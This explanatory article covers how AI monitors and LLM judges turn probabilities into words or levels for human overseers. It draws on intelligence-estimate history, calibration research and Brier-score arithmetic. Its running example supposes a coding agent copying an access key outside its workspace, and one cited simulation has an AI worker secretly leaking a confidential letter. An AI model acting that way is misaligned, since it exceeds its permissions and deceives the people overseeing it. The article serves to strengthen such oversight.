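# How AI monitors and judges should report uncertainty to human decision makers

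## The problem: a computed probability becomes a word or a level

An AI monitor is an AI system that reads another system's activity, such as the commands a coding agent runs, and flags what may need human attention. An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares outputs in place of a human rater. Both often compute a probability, such as a 7% chance that a session broke the rules or an 80% chance that one answer is better than another. The overseer, the person who receives the report and decides what to do about it, often sees something less precise, such as the word "unlikely", a yellow icon or the level "Low". Conveying the uncertainty to the overseer is only partly a machine-learning problem. Intelligence analysts, weather forecasters and alarm designers worked on similar problems long before language models existed, and forecasting instructors still teach the subject with a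 case from 1961.

### "A fair chance"

In January 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, to review a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro's government. Brigadier General David Gray led the review committee. The Chiefs agreed that the plan had about a 30% chance of succeeding, according to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018). Their report of 3 February did not include this figure. It said that the plan, if carried out in time, had "a fair chance of ultimate success" (*Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, in *Foreign Relations of the United States*). Gray later explained that he and his colleagues had expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable odds.

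Other readers also interpreted the phrase differently. *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) reports that Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara recalled understanding it as a warning, like a grade of C. David Shoup, the Marine Corps commandant, thought the plan should have accomplished the mission. The exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in April and lost within three days, and Kennedy later wondered why no one had told him the operation might fail.

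The record is messier than the usual story. The 30% is Gray's recollection, which he gave to the historian Peter Wyden about fifteen years later, and another popular retelling gives 25%. The memorandum concerned an earlier version of the plan, with a landing near the town of Trinidad; the CIA moved the target to the Bay of Pigs only in mid-March, according to the *Summary of Print Volume X* in *Foreign Relations of the United States*. A few lines above "fair chance", the Chiefs also gave a "favorable assessment" of the likelihood of initial military success, so "fair chance" was not the only phrase that could encourage a hopeful reader. Bates and Rosenbloom (1998), in *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs*, add that Gray's committee had been more pessimistic than the Chiefs' final text, because the Chiefs thought it out of place to criticise another agency's operation. A confident telegram from a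 Marine colonel four days before the landing largely settled Kennedy's remaining doubts. Still, senior people read the same phrase, formed opposite ideas of the odds, and didn't find out until the invasion was over, though nobody can show that a number would have stopped it.

### Kent's discovery and his scale

Sherman Kent had encountered the same problem ten years earlier, in the office that wrote the government's most authoritative intelligence estimates. He recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that an estimate of March 1951 called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his staff had understood the odds to be much lower.

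Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates the same question. They had reviewed and approved the wording, but their answers were spread between about 20% and 80%. This bothered him more than the State Department's confusion did, because the Board had never agreed on the odds and the phrase had hidden the disagreement.

His remedy was a bounded word scale, a fixed list of probability words, each with a numerical range. He and a colleague, Max Foster, first wrote down eleven phrases and attached odds to them. They dropped that version because the evidence in their work couldn't support such fine distinctions and readers would not have understood them from the words. In their second attempt, they started from the numbers and used five steps between certainty and impossibility.

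| Kent's phrase | Centre | Give or take about | Implied range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points | 2–12% |

The ranges leave small gaps (a 15% chance has no phrase), though Kent meant them as approximate. He reserved "possible", without any adjective, for things that were neither certain nor impossible and to which the analyst could not assign odds. He also noted in a footnote that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but an analyst who follows the chart and calls it "improbable" will probably sound more dismissive than intended. This problem applies directly to monitoring, and Kent's advice was to use a few more words.

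Some of Kent's colleagues liked the chart and some laughed at it. The ones he called "poets" objected that a writer on such matters could convey only a general sense, and that fixed definitions gave language a false precision. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary, and a CIA headnote to a later reprint of his essay records that his efforts at quantification "did not prevail". US intelligence guidelines now, however, sort probability words into seven numerical ranges, according to Friedman and colleagues.

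### Five points at which the judgment can change

Suppose a company runs coding agents and has an AI monitor read every finished session for one violation, copying an access key outside the agent's workspace. For one session, the monitor computes a 7% probability that this happened. That judgment passes through five stages before a person acts on it.

1. The model forms the judgment. The 7% may already be wrong. If 20 of every 100 sessions like this one turn out to contain a copied key, no choice of label further on will repair the error.
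2. The model states it. When someone asks a model how sure it is, the number or phrase it writes is its stated confidence, and this can differ from what it computed. It may write 5%, or a rounder 10%, or "unlikely".
3. The system groups it. Say the company's software marks everything below 10% as Low, 10% to 40% as Medium and the rest as High. The session goes into Low, next to sessions at 0.1%. Had the model rounded up to 10% a moment earlier, the session would have gone into Medium. Replacing a fine-grained probability with one of a few categories is called coarsening.
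4. The overseer reads it. One overseer takes Low to mean about one in a hundred. Another takes it to mean that the monitor found nothing.
5. The overseer acts. Opening the session takes 10 minutes, and a stolen key that nobody catches costs 600 minutes of repair. At 7%, leaving the session unread costs 42 minutes on average (0.07 × 600), so the 10 minutes are well spent, at least if the review reliably finds the key in time. The overseer who understood 1% expects a loss of 6 minutes and moves on.

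Each step here is defensible on its own, but the final decision is still wrong. A better model would not have prevented it, since the 7% could have been exactly right. Kent's chart might not have prevented it either, because 7% is the centre of "almost certainly not", and someone who reads that phrase is unlikely to spend ten minutes checking.

Commercial products already make this conversion. The clearest public examples are filters that screen single messages, which is a simpler job than monitoring an agent. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes a score between 0.0 and 1.0 for how likely a response is to be harmful. The system rounds this score to one decimal place, then converts it to NEGLIGIBLE, LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH. The rounding alone would turn 0.07 into 0.1 and 0.04 into 0.0. In a sample output from OpenAI, each category has both a score and a true-or-false value. A score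 of 0.95 for hate becomes "true", while 0.12 for violence and 0.03 for sexual content become "false". The scores stay in the output, so a developer can pass them on, but OpenAI's *Moderation* advises developers to start with the field that gives only an overall yes or no.

### Likelihood, calibration and the Brier score

Likelihood is the probability that the reported claim is true. "7% that the agent copied a key out of its workspace" is a likelihood, but "7% suspicious" isn't, because it doesn't state a claim that could turn out true or false. Likelihood is distinct from the strength of the evidence behind the estimate and from the severity of the harm if the claim is true.

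It is nearly impossible to judge a single probability estimate right or wrong. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives the example of a general who puts the chance of winning a battle at 70% and loses. The general may have judged badly or may have been unlucky. The standard solution is to collect all the battles to which generals gave a 70% chance of winning and count how many they won. If they won about 70 in 100, the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For the monitor, the test is whether about 14 of the next 200 sessions it puts at 7% contain a copied key. This test is easier to run on an AI monitor than on the Joint Chiefs, because the monitor may issue more judgments in a day than they did in a career, provided that someone establishes what happened in enough of the sessions.

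Calibration alone does not make a monitor useful. If 1% of sessions contain a violation, a monitor that reports 1% for every session is perfectly calibrated but gives the overseer no way to choose which session to open.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 60% for events that happen 60% of the time averages 0.24, slightly better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%.

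The Brier score needs careful handling when events are rare. The monitor that answers "1%" every time, in a setting where 1% is correct on average, scores 0.0099, which looks very good. The misreading in the example above also barely changes the score. When the true chance is 7%, saying 7% gives an average score of 0.0651 and saying 1% gives 0.0687. Yet the overseer opens the session at 7% and skips it at 1%. A small loss on the Brier score can accompany a large loss in the decision, so the score alone can't show whether a reporting scheme is good enough.

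### What an alert is worth

Once the system turns probabilities into alerts, it can be wrong in two ways. It can raise a false alarm, which is an alert on a harmless session, or it can miss a violation by raising no alert. If the company lowers the probability threshold for alerts, it gets fewer misses but more false alarms. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect.

How much an overseer should believe an alert depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common violations are among the sessions examined. The table shows results for a monitor that alerts on 90% of violations and 5% of harmless sessions, run on 10,000 sessions in three settings. The last column gives the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true.

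| Base rate | Violations | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 1 | about 500 | about 2% |

The monitor performs equally well in all three rows. In the first row, two in three alerts are real, while in the last an overseer has to open more than fifty alerts, on average, to find one violation. If the interface shows the same red "High" in each setting, the word stands for a different probability each time, and an overseer who moves from one team to another can't tell this from the screen.

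### Why anyone uses categories

There are decent reasons to report a word or a level instead of the 7%, even though the conversion can lose a lot of information. These reasons apply to AI monitors to different degrees.

An overseer can ignore a session, read it, or halt the agent, so every probability has to lead to one of those choices. A reader's reply to *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, an article about a workshop by the forecasting company Good Judgment, points out that a 55% chance of rain and a 98% chance both mean taking an umbrella. This is a good argument for having categories somewhere, but a weaker one for letting the monitor's software set them, because the software may not know how much harm a missed violation would do. A team guarding payment systems and a team running throwaway experiments could reasonably want to respond differently to a 7% probability, but the software shows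 both of them the same label, "Low".

Attention is limited too. Someone with 600 sessions to get through before lunch will not weigh 600 percentages, and a colour sorts the list at a glance. (Sorting by the number would do much the same, without the cut-offs.)

Words are also easier to produce than numbers, because people hedge fluently and dislike committing themselves. Kent complained that analysts choose phrases that seem to have a definite meaning but relieve the author of responsibility for it. This reason mostly doesn't apply to an AI monitor whose software already has a score, since displaying the score takes no extra effort. It still applies to some extent when a language model writes its report in prose, because somebody has to ask for the number.

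The main objection to numbers is that they suggest a precision that isn't there. Friedman and colleagues quote Mark Lowenthal, who asks in a leading intelligence textbook what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". They also quote the US National Intelligence Council, which explained in 2007 that numerical ratings would imply "more rigor than we intend".

Numbers don't always help. In April 2011 President Barack Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Friedman recounts that the head of the CIA's bin Laden unit said 95%, the agency's deputy director said about 60%, and teams told to argue the sceptical side went as low as 30 or 40%. Obama reportedly said that the discussion had given him "not more certainty but more confusion", and later that such estimates disguised uncertainty.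 Everyone had used numbers, but they still didn't know what to do with the disagreement. Friedman considers this more troubling than the Bay of Pigs, where the problem was only what the words meant. But the numbers did let Obama see that his advisers disagreed, which he might not have known if they had all said "probably".

For an AI monitor, Lowenthal's question can be answered by checking whether sessions scored at 7% contain violations noticeably more often than sessions scored at 2%. If they do, labeling both Low discards real information. Otherwise the label loses nothing, because the gap between the two scores doesn't reflect a meaningful difference in how often violations occur.

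## How an AI judge or monitor arrives at the confidence it states

A language model has no built-in measure of how sure it is, so anyone who wants a figure like 7% for an agent's session has to choose a procedure for getting it. Different procedures can give very different figures for the same model and session. The four in common use are asking the model for a number, reading the probabilities of its answer tokens, running it many times and counting how often it gives each answer, and training a small predictor on its internal states.

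### Four ways to get a figure

The easiest way to get a confidence figure from a model is to ask for one. The prompt requests a verdict and a number from 0 to 100, and the model writes both. This works with any model, including commercial ones that return only text. But the model produces "95" the same way it produces any other word, so the number may depend as much on how people usually write percentages as on the case being judged.

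Token probabilities come closer to the underlying computation. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before writing each one it assigns a probability to every possible token. If the verdict is a single letter, A or B, software can look up the probability the model gave each letter. The model computes a raw score for each, and the probability of A is e^(score A) / (e^(score A) + e^(score B)). If A's score is 2 higher than B's, the probability of A is 88%. This measures how strongly the model leaned towards A when it wrote the verdict. The method requires access to the token probabilities, which commercial services often withhold. It also works less well for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before the verdict. These models have usually reached a conclusion by the time they write the final letter, so that letter gets nearly all the probability even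 if the model wavered while reasoning.

Sampling means giving the model the same case several times, with some randomness switched on, and counting the verdicts. If 8 of 10 runs find a violation, the confidence is 80%. Sampling needs only the model's text output, but ten runs take ten times as much compute as one. It measures consistency, and a model with a firm misconception will be consistently wrong. Ten runs are also too few for rare events, because they can only produce multiples of 10%. Distinguishing a session that would be flagged in 7% of runs from one that would be flagged in 2% would take hundreds of runs.

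A probe is a small formula, usually linear, that uses the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing the text) to predict whether the verdict is right. Training a probe requires access to those activations and a set of verdicts that somebody has already checked. Its predictions are based on whatever patterns in the activations correlated with correct verdicts in that set.

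All four procedures usually give confidence in the verdict, not the likelihood of a violation. A monitor that answers "no violation, 95% sure" has put the likelihood of a violation at 5%. In the access-key example, that is high enough for the overseer to open the session. If the monitor writes 95 next to every session it clears, the overseer should open all of them, so the monitor doesn't help the overseer choose which sessions to open.

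Switching procedures doesn't necessarily fix overconfidence. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran 14 models as judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers in which one answer is correct and the other subtly wrong. They measured expected calibration error, which is computed by grouping verdicts by confidence and averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy across the groups, with larger groups weighted more. GPT-4o picked the right answer about half the time. Its calibration error was 39 percentage points when they asked it for a number, 45 with token probabilities and 47 with ten samples. Better judges had smaller errors. Qwen3-235B was right 77% of the time and had an error of 12 points when asked for a number. The pairs are deliberately hard and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so a current judge doing ordinary work would probably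 show smaller gaps.

### How a distribution over scores becomes one score

Many judges give a score from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between two answers. These judges, too, assign a probability to each possible score but usually report only the most probable one. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge scoring a travel blog post, which put 62% on a score of 3, 38% on 4 and almost nothing on the rest. The reported score was 3, the same as if the judge had put 99% on 3.

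The loss can be larger than that. In this made-up example, two answers get the same score:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Reported score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0% | 5% | 50% | 35% | 10% | 3 | 3.50 |
| Answer B | 15% | 30% | 50% | 5% | 0% | 3 | 2.45 |

The means differ by more than a full point. If the scores were a monitor's ratings of how suspicious two sessions look, the overseer would see a 3 for both, even though the monitor assigned the first a 45% chance of deserving a 4 or 5 and the second a 5% chance.

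Wang and colleagues state this as a theorem with a short proof. If a judge assigns probability ε, which is below one half, to score a and the remaining 1 − ε to a different score m, then m is always the most probable score. A judge that reports its most probable score therefore reports m for every such ε, even though the mean, m + ε(a − m), changes with ε. With m = 3 and a = 4, the mean is 3.1 when ε is 0.1 and 3.4 when ε is 0.4. The judge with ε = 0.4 is also much less certain (its distribution has higher entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty), and the reported 3 hides that as well.

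The theorem shows that the mean can distinguish cases that have the same top score, but the mean still loses information. A judge that is certain of a 3 and a judge split evenly between 1 and 5 both have a mean of 3. In monitoring, the even split is the alarming case because it means a 50% chance of the worst rating. Keeping the whole distribution, or at least the probability of reaching the level that calls for action, would be safer.

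The team's method, TrustJudge, has the judge score on a finer scale, such as 1 to 100, averages the possible scores weighted by the probability the judge gives each, and converts the result back to the original scale. For head-to-head comparisons, it can show the judge the two answers in both orders and add up the probabilities. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, scores contradicted head-to-head verdicts in 23.3% of pairs under ordinary scoring and 14.9% under TrustJudge. For GPT-4o, the rate fell from 28.0% to 22.6%. The team also checked groups of five answers for inconsistent preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. With the Llama judge, 15.2% of groups had such an inconsistency without TrustJudge and 4.4% with it.

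Some of this gain comes from having fewer ties. Two answers that both score 3 count as a contradiction if the judge prefers one of them head to head, and means with decimals seldom tie. Accuracy improved less than consistency did. The Llama judge's agreement with human-checked comparisons rose from 80.4% to 81.6%, though a much smaller model's rose from 72.1% to 78.9%. G-Eval, an older method that also uses the token probabilities, had already brought the 70B judge's contradictions down to 15.8%. Most of the benefit seems to come from using the distribution at all, and less from how this method uses it.

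### Models have favourite numbers

If token probabilities are unavailable, the monitor's builder has to ask the monitor to state its confidence, and the rating scale matters. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave six models questions from three datasets: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Each model answered and then rated its confidence as a whole number, from no confidence at the bottom of the scale to certainty at the top.

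On the usual scale of 0 to 100, the models used 15 to 28 of the 101 numbers. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of 100 in 68% of cases and was right in only 79% of those.

| Model | Most common number | Share of answers | Right when writing it | Efficiency, 0–5 | Efficiency, 0–20 | Efficiency, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
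| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 71% | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

A useful confidence is high when the model is right and low when it is wrong. How well it can separate right answers from wrong ones depends partly on how good the model is at the task, so Dai and Wang borrow a ratio from research on human self-knowledge, shown in the efficiency columns. It divides how well the confidence separates the answers by how well it could, given the model's ability. A ratio of 1 means the confidence carries all the information the model has about its own correctness, and 0 means it carries none.

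Every model did better on a scale of 0 to 20 than on 0 to 100, and did worst on 0 to 5. A seventh model, the older Llama-3-8B, showed the same pattern. The advantage of 0 to 20 was the same size when the researchers added randomness to the output or reworded the prompt, though they ran those checks on only one or two models. The paper's formulas derive both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio from the confidence numbers, so the ratio's absolute values are harder to interpret than in human experiments. But calibration error, which doesn't depend on the ratio, also fell on the 0 to 20 scale, from 8 points to 5 for GPT-5.2 and from 15 to 11 for Gemini.

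The 0 to 20 scale probably does better because it weakens the models' preference for familiar round numbers. In the two open models where the researchers could inspect token probabilities, multiples of five accounted for 92% to 94% of the leading candidates' probability on the 0 to 100 scale and 67% to 70% on the 0 to 20 scale. Finer resolution can't explain the advantage, because a scale of 0 to 20 has 21 steps, the same as the multiples of five from 0 to 100, and the models were already writing multiples of five around 90% of the time or more.

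This tendency can override instructions. On a scale of 60 to 100, where 60 meant no confidence, the models still gave numbers near the top, and GPT-5.2's efficiency dropped from 0.92 to 0.69. On a scale of 3 to 38, 21% of Qwen3-30B's answers were clearly outside the range.

Dai and Wang recommend a 0–20 scale as an alternative to the standard one. This is reasonable for a model rating its own exam answers, which mostly belong in the upper half of the scale, but a monitor looking for rare violations needs small steps near zero. Each step on a 0–20 scale is 5 percentage points, so a session with a 2% chance of a violation rounds to 0, as does a session with a 1 in 10,000 chance. In the access-key example, a session is worth opening if the chance is above 1.7% (10 minutes divided by 600), so a score of 0 would not show whether to open it. A scale with steps such as "1 in 1,000" and "1 in 100"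 might suit a monitor better, but the study did not test one.

### Reading confidence from internal states

A probe estimates confidence from the judge's activations, so it doesn't depend on the number the judge writes. In *Calibrating LLM Judges* (December 2025), Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues tested probes on eight judges that reason before choosing the better of two answers. They took the judge's activations at the last token for each case, then fitted a linear formula to predict from them whether the verdict was correct, choosing the formula with the lowest Brier score. Activations from the middle layers worked best. The prompt also told the judge to put its uncertainty into words before the verdict, so the probe could draw on any hedging.

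They trained the probes on about 23,000 comparisons, some with an objectively correct answer and some reflecting human preference, and then tested them on two benchmarks that the probes had not seen. These are the calibration errors, in percentage points, for a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge:

| Method | Same sources as training (objective tasks) | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 13.1 | 14.5 | 4.5 |
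| Ten samples, majority vote | 20.2 | 22.4 | 4.1 |
| Probe | 2.5 | 7.7 | 6.7 |

On the objective tasks and on JudgeBench, the probe is far better calibrated and uses about a tenth of the compute that sampling does. It does worse than stated confidence on RewardBench, and the gap is larger for some other judges. With a Qwen judge, the probe's error there was 10.6 points, against 2.7 for stated confidence. RewardBench is easier, so the judges are usually right and their habit of stating high confidence happens to match their accuracy, while the probes were too cautious. Radharapu and colleagues argue that this caution is worth accepting where false confidence is harmful, as it often is. But a probe that is too cautious about the verdict "no violation" also sends more harmless sessions to the overseer.

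The probe cut the Llama judge's calibration error roughly in half but barely improved its ability to tell correct verdicts from wrong ones, which matters more for monitoring. The same paper reports this ability less prominently, as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would give 50%. On JudgeBench, the Llama judge's stated confidence reached 58.0% and the probe 58.1%, so the probe mostly learned that the judge should be less sure in general. For the Qwen judge, the figures were 69.2% and 71.2%.

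Probes are also hard to use in practice. A company that accesses its judge through a text-only service can't read the activations a probe needs. Training a probe requires correct verdicts, which are hard to get for the subtle violations that matter most, and the probe may need retraining whenever the judge changes.

### Correctness or commitment

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that the confidence a model states is an estimate of correctness that runs too high. If it were, overconfidence would be a fairly simple problem. In the experiment, a model answered a question and rated its confidence. A later prompt showed it the answer again and had it choose between giving the answer to a user and replying "I don't know". The model didn't know about this choice when it rated its confidence.

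A number that estimates correctness should predict whether the answer is right, and it should predict whether the model withholds the answer mainly because models withhold wrong answers more often. Across eight models and four sets of questions, stated confidence predicted withholding better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Token probabilities predicted both about equally well. In the four models that don't reason before answering, token probabilities also predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.51 to 0.68.

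Stated confidence could predict whether a model withholds an answer better than whether the answer is correct simply because the model withholds answers when its confidence falls below some level. Confidence would then predict withholding almost perfectly, even if it were a genuine but noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran tested this explanation by removing from the stated confidence everything that the token probabilities could account for. If the remainder were noise, it should predict neither withholding nor correctness. For ratings given in words, it still predicted withholding (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Part of stated confidence therefore seems to be related to whether the model will give an answer but has little to do with whether the answer is correct.

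Evidence from inside one model, Gemma 4, fits this reading. A probe on the activations just after the answer, before the model had seen the prompt about withholding, predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would withhold the answer. A similar probe for correctness reached only 0.66. When Kumaran shifted the activations in a direction associated with low stated confidence, the model withheld more answers.

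The argument depends on token probabilities being a good stand-in for the model's evidence about the answer, which is plausible for models that answer at once. The argument is weaker for reasoning models. The gap between how well stated confidence predicts withholding and how well it predicts correctness appeared in 15 of 16 combinations of reasoning model and dataset, but stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in 4 of the 7 cases where Kumaran could compare them. Stated confidence, though flawed, may therefore be the best signal available for those models. The experiment used exam-style questions, not agent sessions. If the finding carries over, a monitor's "violation, 90%" is partly a forecast that the model would repeat the accusation if asked again, so asking again is a poor way to check it.

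### Results for 2026 models

Some newer models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times. The questions were split equally among spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, recall of exact words from well-known books, and things a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The prompt explained that a confidence of 25 meant a random guess among the four options.

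The team compares each model's Brier score with 0.1875, the score of someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. This comparison can mislead, because a model that is right 67% of the time and states 67% every time scores 0.22, which also looks worse than guessing. The last column gives a fairer baseline, the score each model would have received by stating its own overall accuracy every time, which equals accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

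| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score from always stating own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
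| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score, but Gemini was right more often, while Claude's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's case-by-case confidence was no better than stating the same number every time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models in the group, would have done much better with a single fixed number. The human comparison comes from one person, who had internet access and one minute per question, so "as good as a human" would be too strong a conclusion.

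Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on ConfidenceBench but tended to write 100 in Dai and Wang's experiment. The questions and prompts probably explain much of the difference. ConfidenceBench includes many obviously unanswerable questions, and its prompt gives the right number to write for them. A monitor reading an agent's session gets no such help, so a model's good calibration on a benchmark is weak evidence of how well calibrated it will be as a monitor.

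*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to monitoring and tests more recent models. It uses simulated cases in which the true probability is known exactly, so the researchers can check each estimate without waiting for many outcomes. One of its three simulations is a safety audit. An AI worker files reports under names that include 16 random letters. In half the cases, it secretly replaces one of them with a confidential letter, at a position that depends on the type of report. The auditing model sees the file name and is told, for instance, that the confidential letter is one of eight. If the letter at the right position is one of those eight, either the worker leaked it or a random letter matched by chance, which happens in 8 of 26 cases without a leak. Since half of all cases are leaks, the probability of a leak is 1 / (1 + 8/26), or 76%. If the letter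 isn't one of the eight, the probability is zero.

The auditing model isn't told which position matters and has to work it out from 25 earlier cases with known outcomes. Of 16 models tested, Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest to the true probabilities in the audit and in a simulation of loan defaults, and GPT-5.6 Terra came closest in a simulation of peer review. Eight of the 16 were "decision models", built to return decisions with probabilities, and these usually offered the best accuracy for their price. In the peer review simulation, raising the number of examples in the prompt from 0 to 50 roughly doubled the average error of GPT-5.6 Luna, while Jev, a decision model, improved. Anyone who adds past cases to a monitor's prompt should check whether its probabilities improve.

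### What a correction can repair

The obvious way to correct a miscalibrated number is to use labelled cases. If Gemini 3.1 Pro is right 79% of the time when it writes 100, software can replace every 100 with 79%. It can do the same for each number the model uses often enough, or fit a smooth curve through them. This takes little computation and needs no access to the model's internals. It fixes overconfidence on cases similar to the labelled ones, but may not work on a new kind of task.

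Rare events make the fitting harder. If 200 labelled sessions each have a 7% chance of containing a violation, luck alone could easily produce 8 or 20 violations instead of the expected 14. A builder with only those sessions couldn't tell whether a stated 7% was correct or should have been 5% or 9%.

The other limitation is that correcting the stated confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones, however much labelled data is available. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) distinguishes two things that researchers call calibration, which are whether stated rates match observed rates and whether confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. A correction that keeps higher numbers higher fixes the rates but doesn't change the ranking, so, as Kumaran notes, it can't change the AUROC. After the correction, Gemini's right and wrong answers at 100 all carry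 the same 79%, and the overseer still can't tell which fifth of them to distrust. In the extreme case, a monitor reports the base rate for every session, and Dai and colleagues show that its remaining error equals all the information that the session contained about the outcome.

Suppose the access-key monitor writes "5%" for 1,000 sessions. In 900 of them the true likelihood of a violation is 1%, and in the other 100 it is 41%. That makes 9 + 41 = 50 expected violations, or 5% of the sessions, so a correction would leave the number unchanged. At 5% every session is worth opening, and the overseer spends 10,000 minutes reading. If the monitor had given the two groups different numbers, the overseer would have opened only the 100 riskier sessions, with 1,000 minutes of reading and an expected 5,400 minutes of repairs from the 9 violations left among the rest. Using a single number therefore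 adds 3,600 minutes, or 60 hours, of work. To save that time, the builder has to find a signal that separates the two groups, perhaps in the token probabilities, in repeated runs or in the activations, and record it before the monitor reduces everything to "5%".

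## What grouping probabilities into categories costs in accuracy

Replacing a monitor's probability with a category such as Low can only reduce accuracy if the probability was right, and the Brier score measures exactly how much. If the probability was wrong, the replacement can make it more or less accurate.

### A formula for the loss

Suppose the true chance of a violation is p and the monitor states f. If the session contains a violation, the score is (f − 1)². If it doesn't, the score is f². The expected score is therefore

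p(f − 1)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term comes from chance, and even a perfect forecaster can't avoid it. The term before it is the penalty for error. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, points out that this penalty depends on the size of the error and not on the true probability. Reporting 20% when the true probability is 10% adds 0.01 to the Brier score on average, the same as reporting 60% when the true probability is 50%.

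Grouping replaces f with r, the single probability that stands for the whole category, often its midpoint. The expected score changes by

(r − p)² − (f − p)²

A positive result is a loss. If the monitor is calibrated, then among sessions it puts at f, a share f contain a violation. So f can take the place of p, and the loss for each session is (r − f)². The average over a category has two parts:

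average loss = variance of f within the category + (mean of f − r)²

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The first part of the loss in accuracy comes from grouping sessions with different probabilities, and the second comes from assigning the group the wrong number.

Suppose the Low category runs from 0 to 10% and holds 1,000 sessions, 950 of them at 0.1% and 50 at 8%. An overseer who reads Low as its midpoint, 5%, is far above the category's actual mean of about 0.5%. The loss from grouping is the variance within the category, 0.0003, plus the squared gap between the midpoint and the mean, 0.0020. Telling the overseer that Low means "about 0.5%" would remove 87% of that loss without adding a category. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) gives the general rule that a given set of categories scores best when each category reports its own observed average. The remaining 0.0003 is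 small, but it is the only part of the score that reflects the 50 sessions at 8%, each of which was worth opening in the access-key example.

When forecasts are calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the formula for the average loss in a category of width w simplifies to w²/12. Halving the width therefore cuts the loss to a quarter.

| Equal categories | Average loss | Compared with a perfect forecaster's score |
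|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.0017 | 1% worse |
| 3 | 0.0093 | 6% worse |
| 2 | 0.0208 | 12.5% worse |
| 1 | 0.0833 | 50% worse |

The last column uses 0.167, the typical score in Hoessly's simulations of a forecaster who knows every true probability. When Hoessly added a random error of up to 20 percentage points to each forecast, the typical score rose by 0.012 to 0.179, a larger loss than sorting perfect forecasts into three categories causes. If a monitor's errors are that large, reducing them is probably a higher priority than changing the number of categories.

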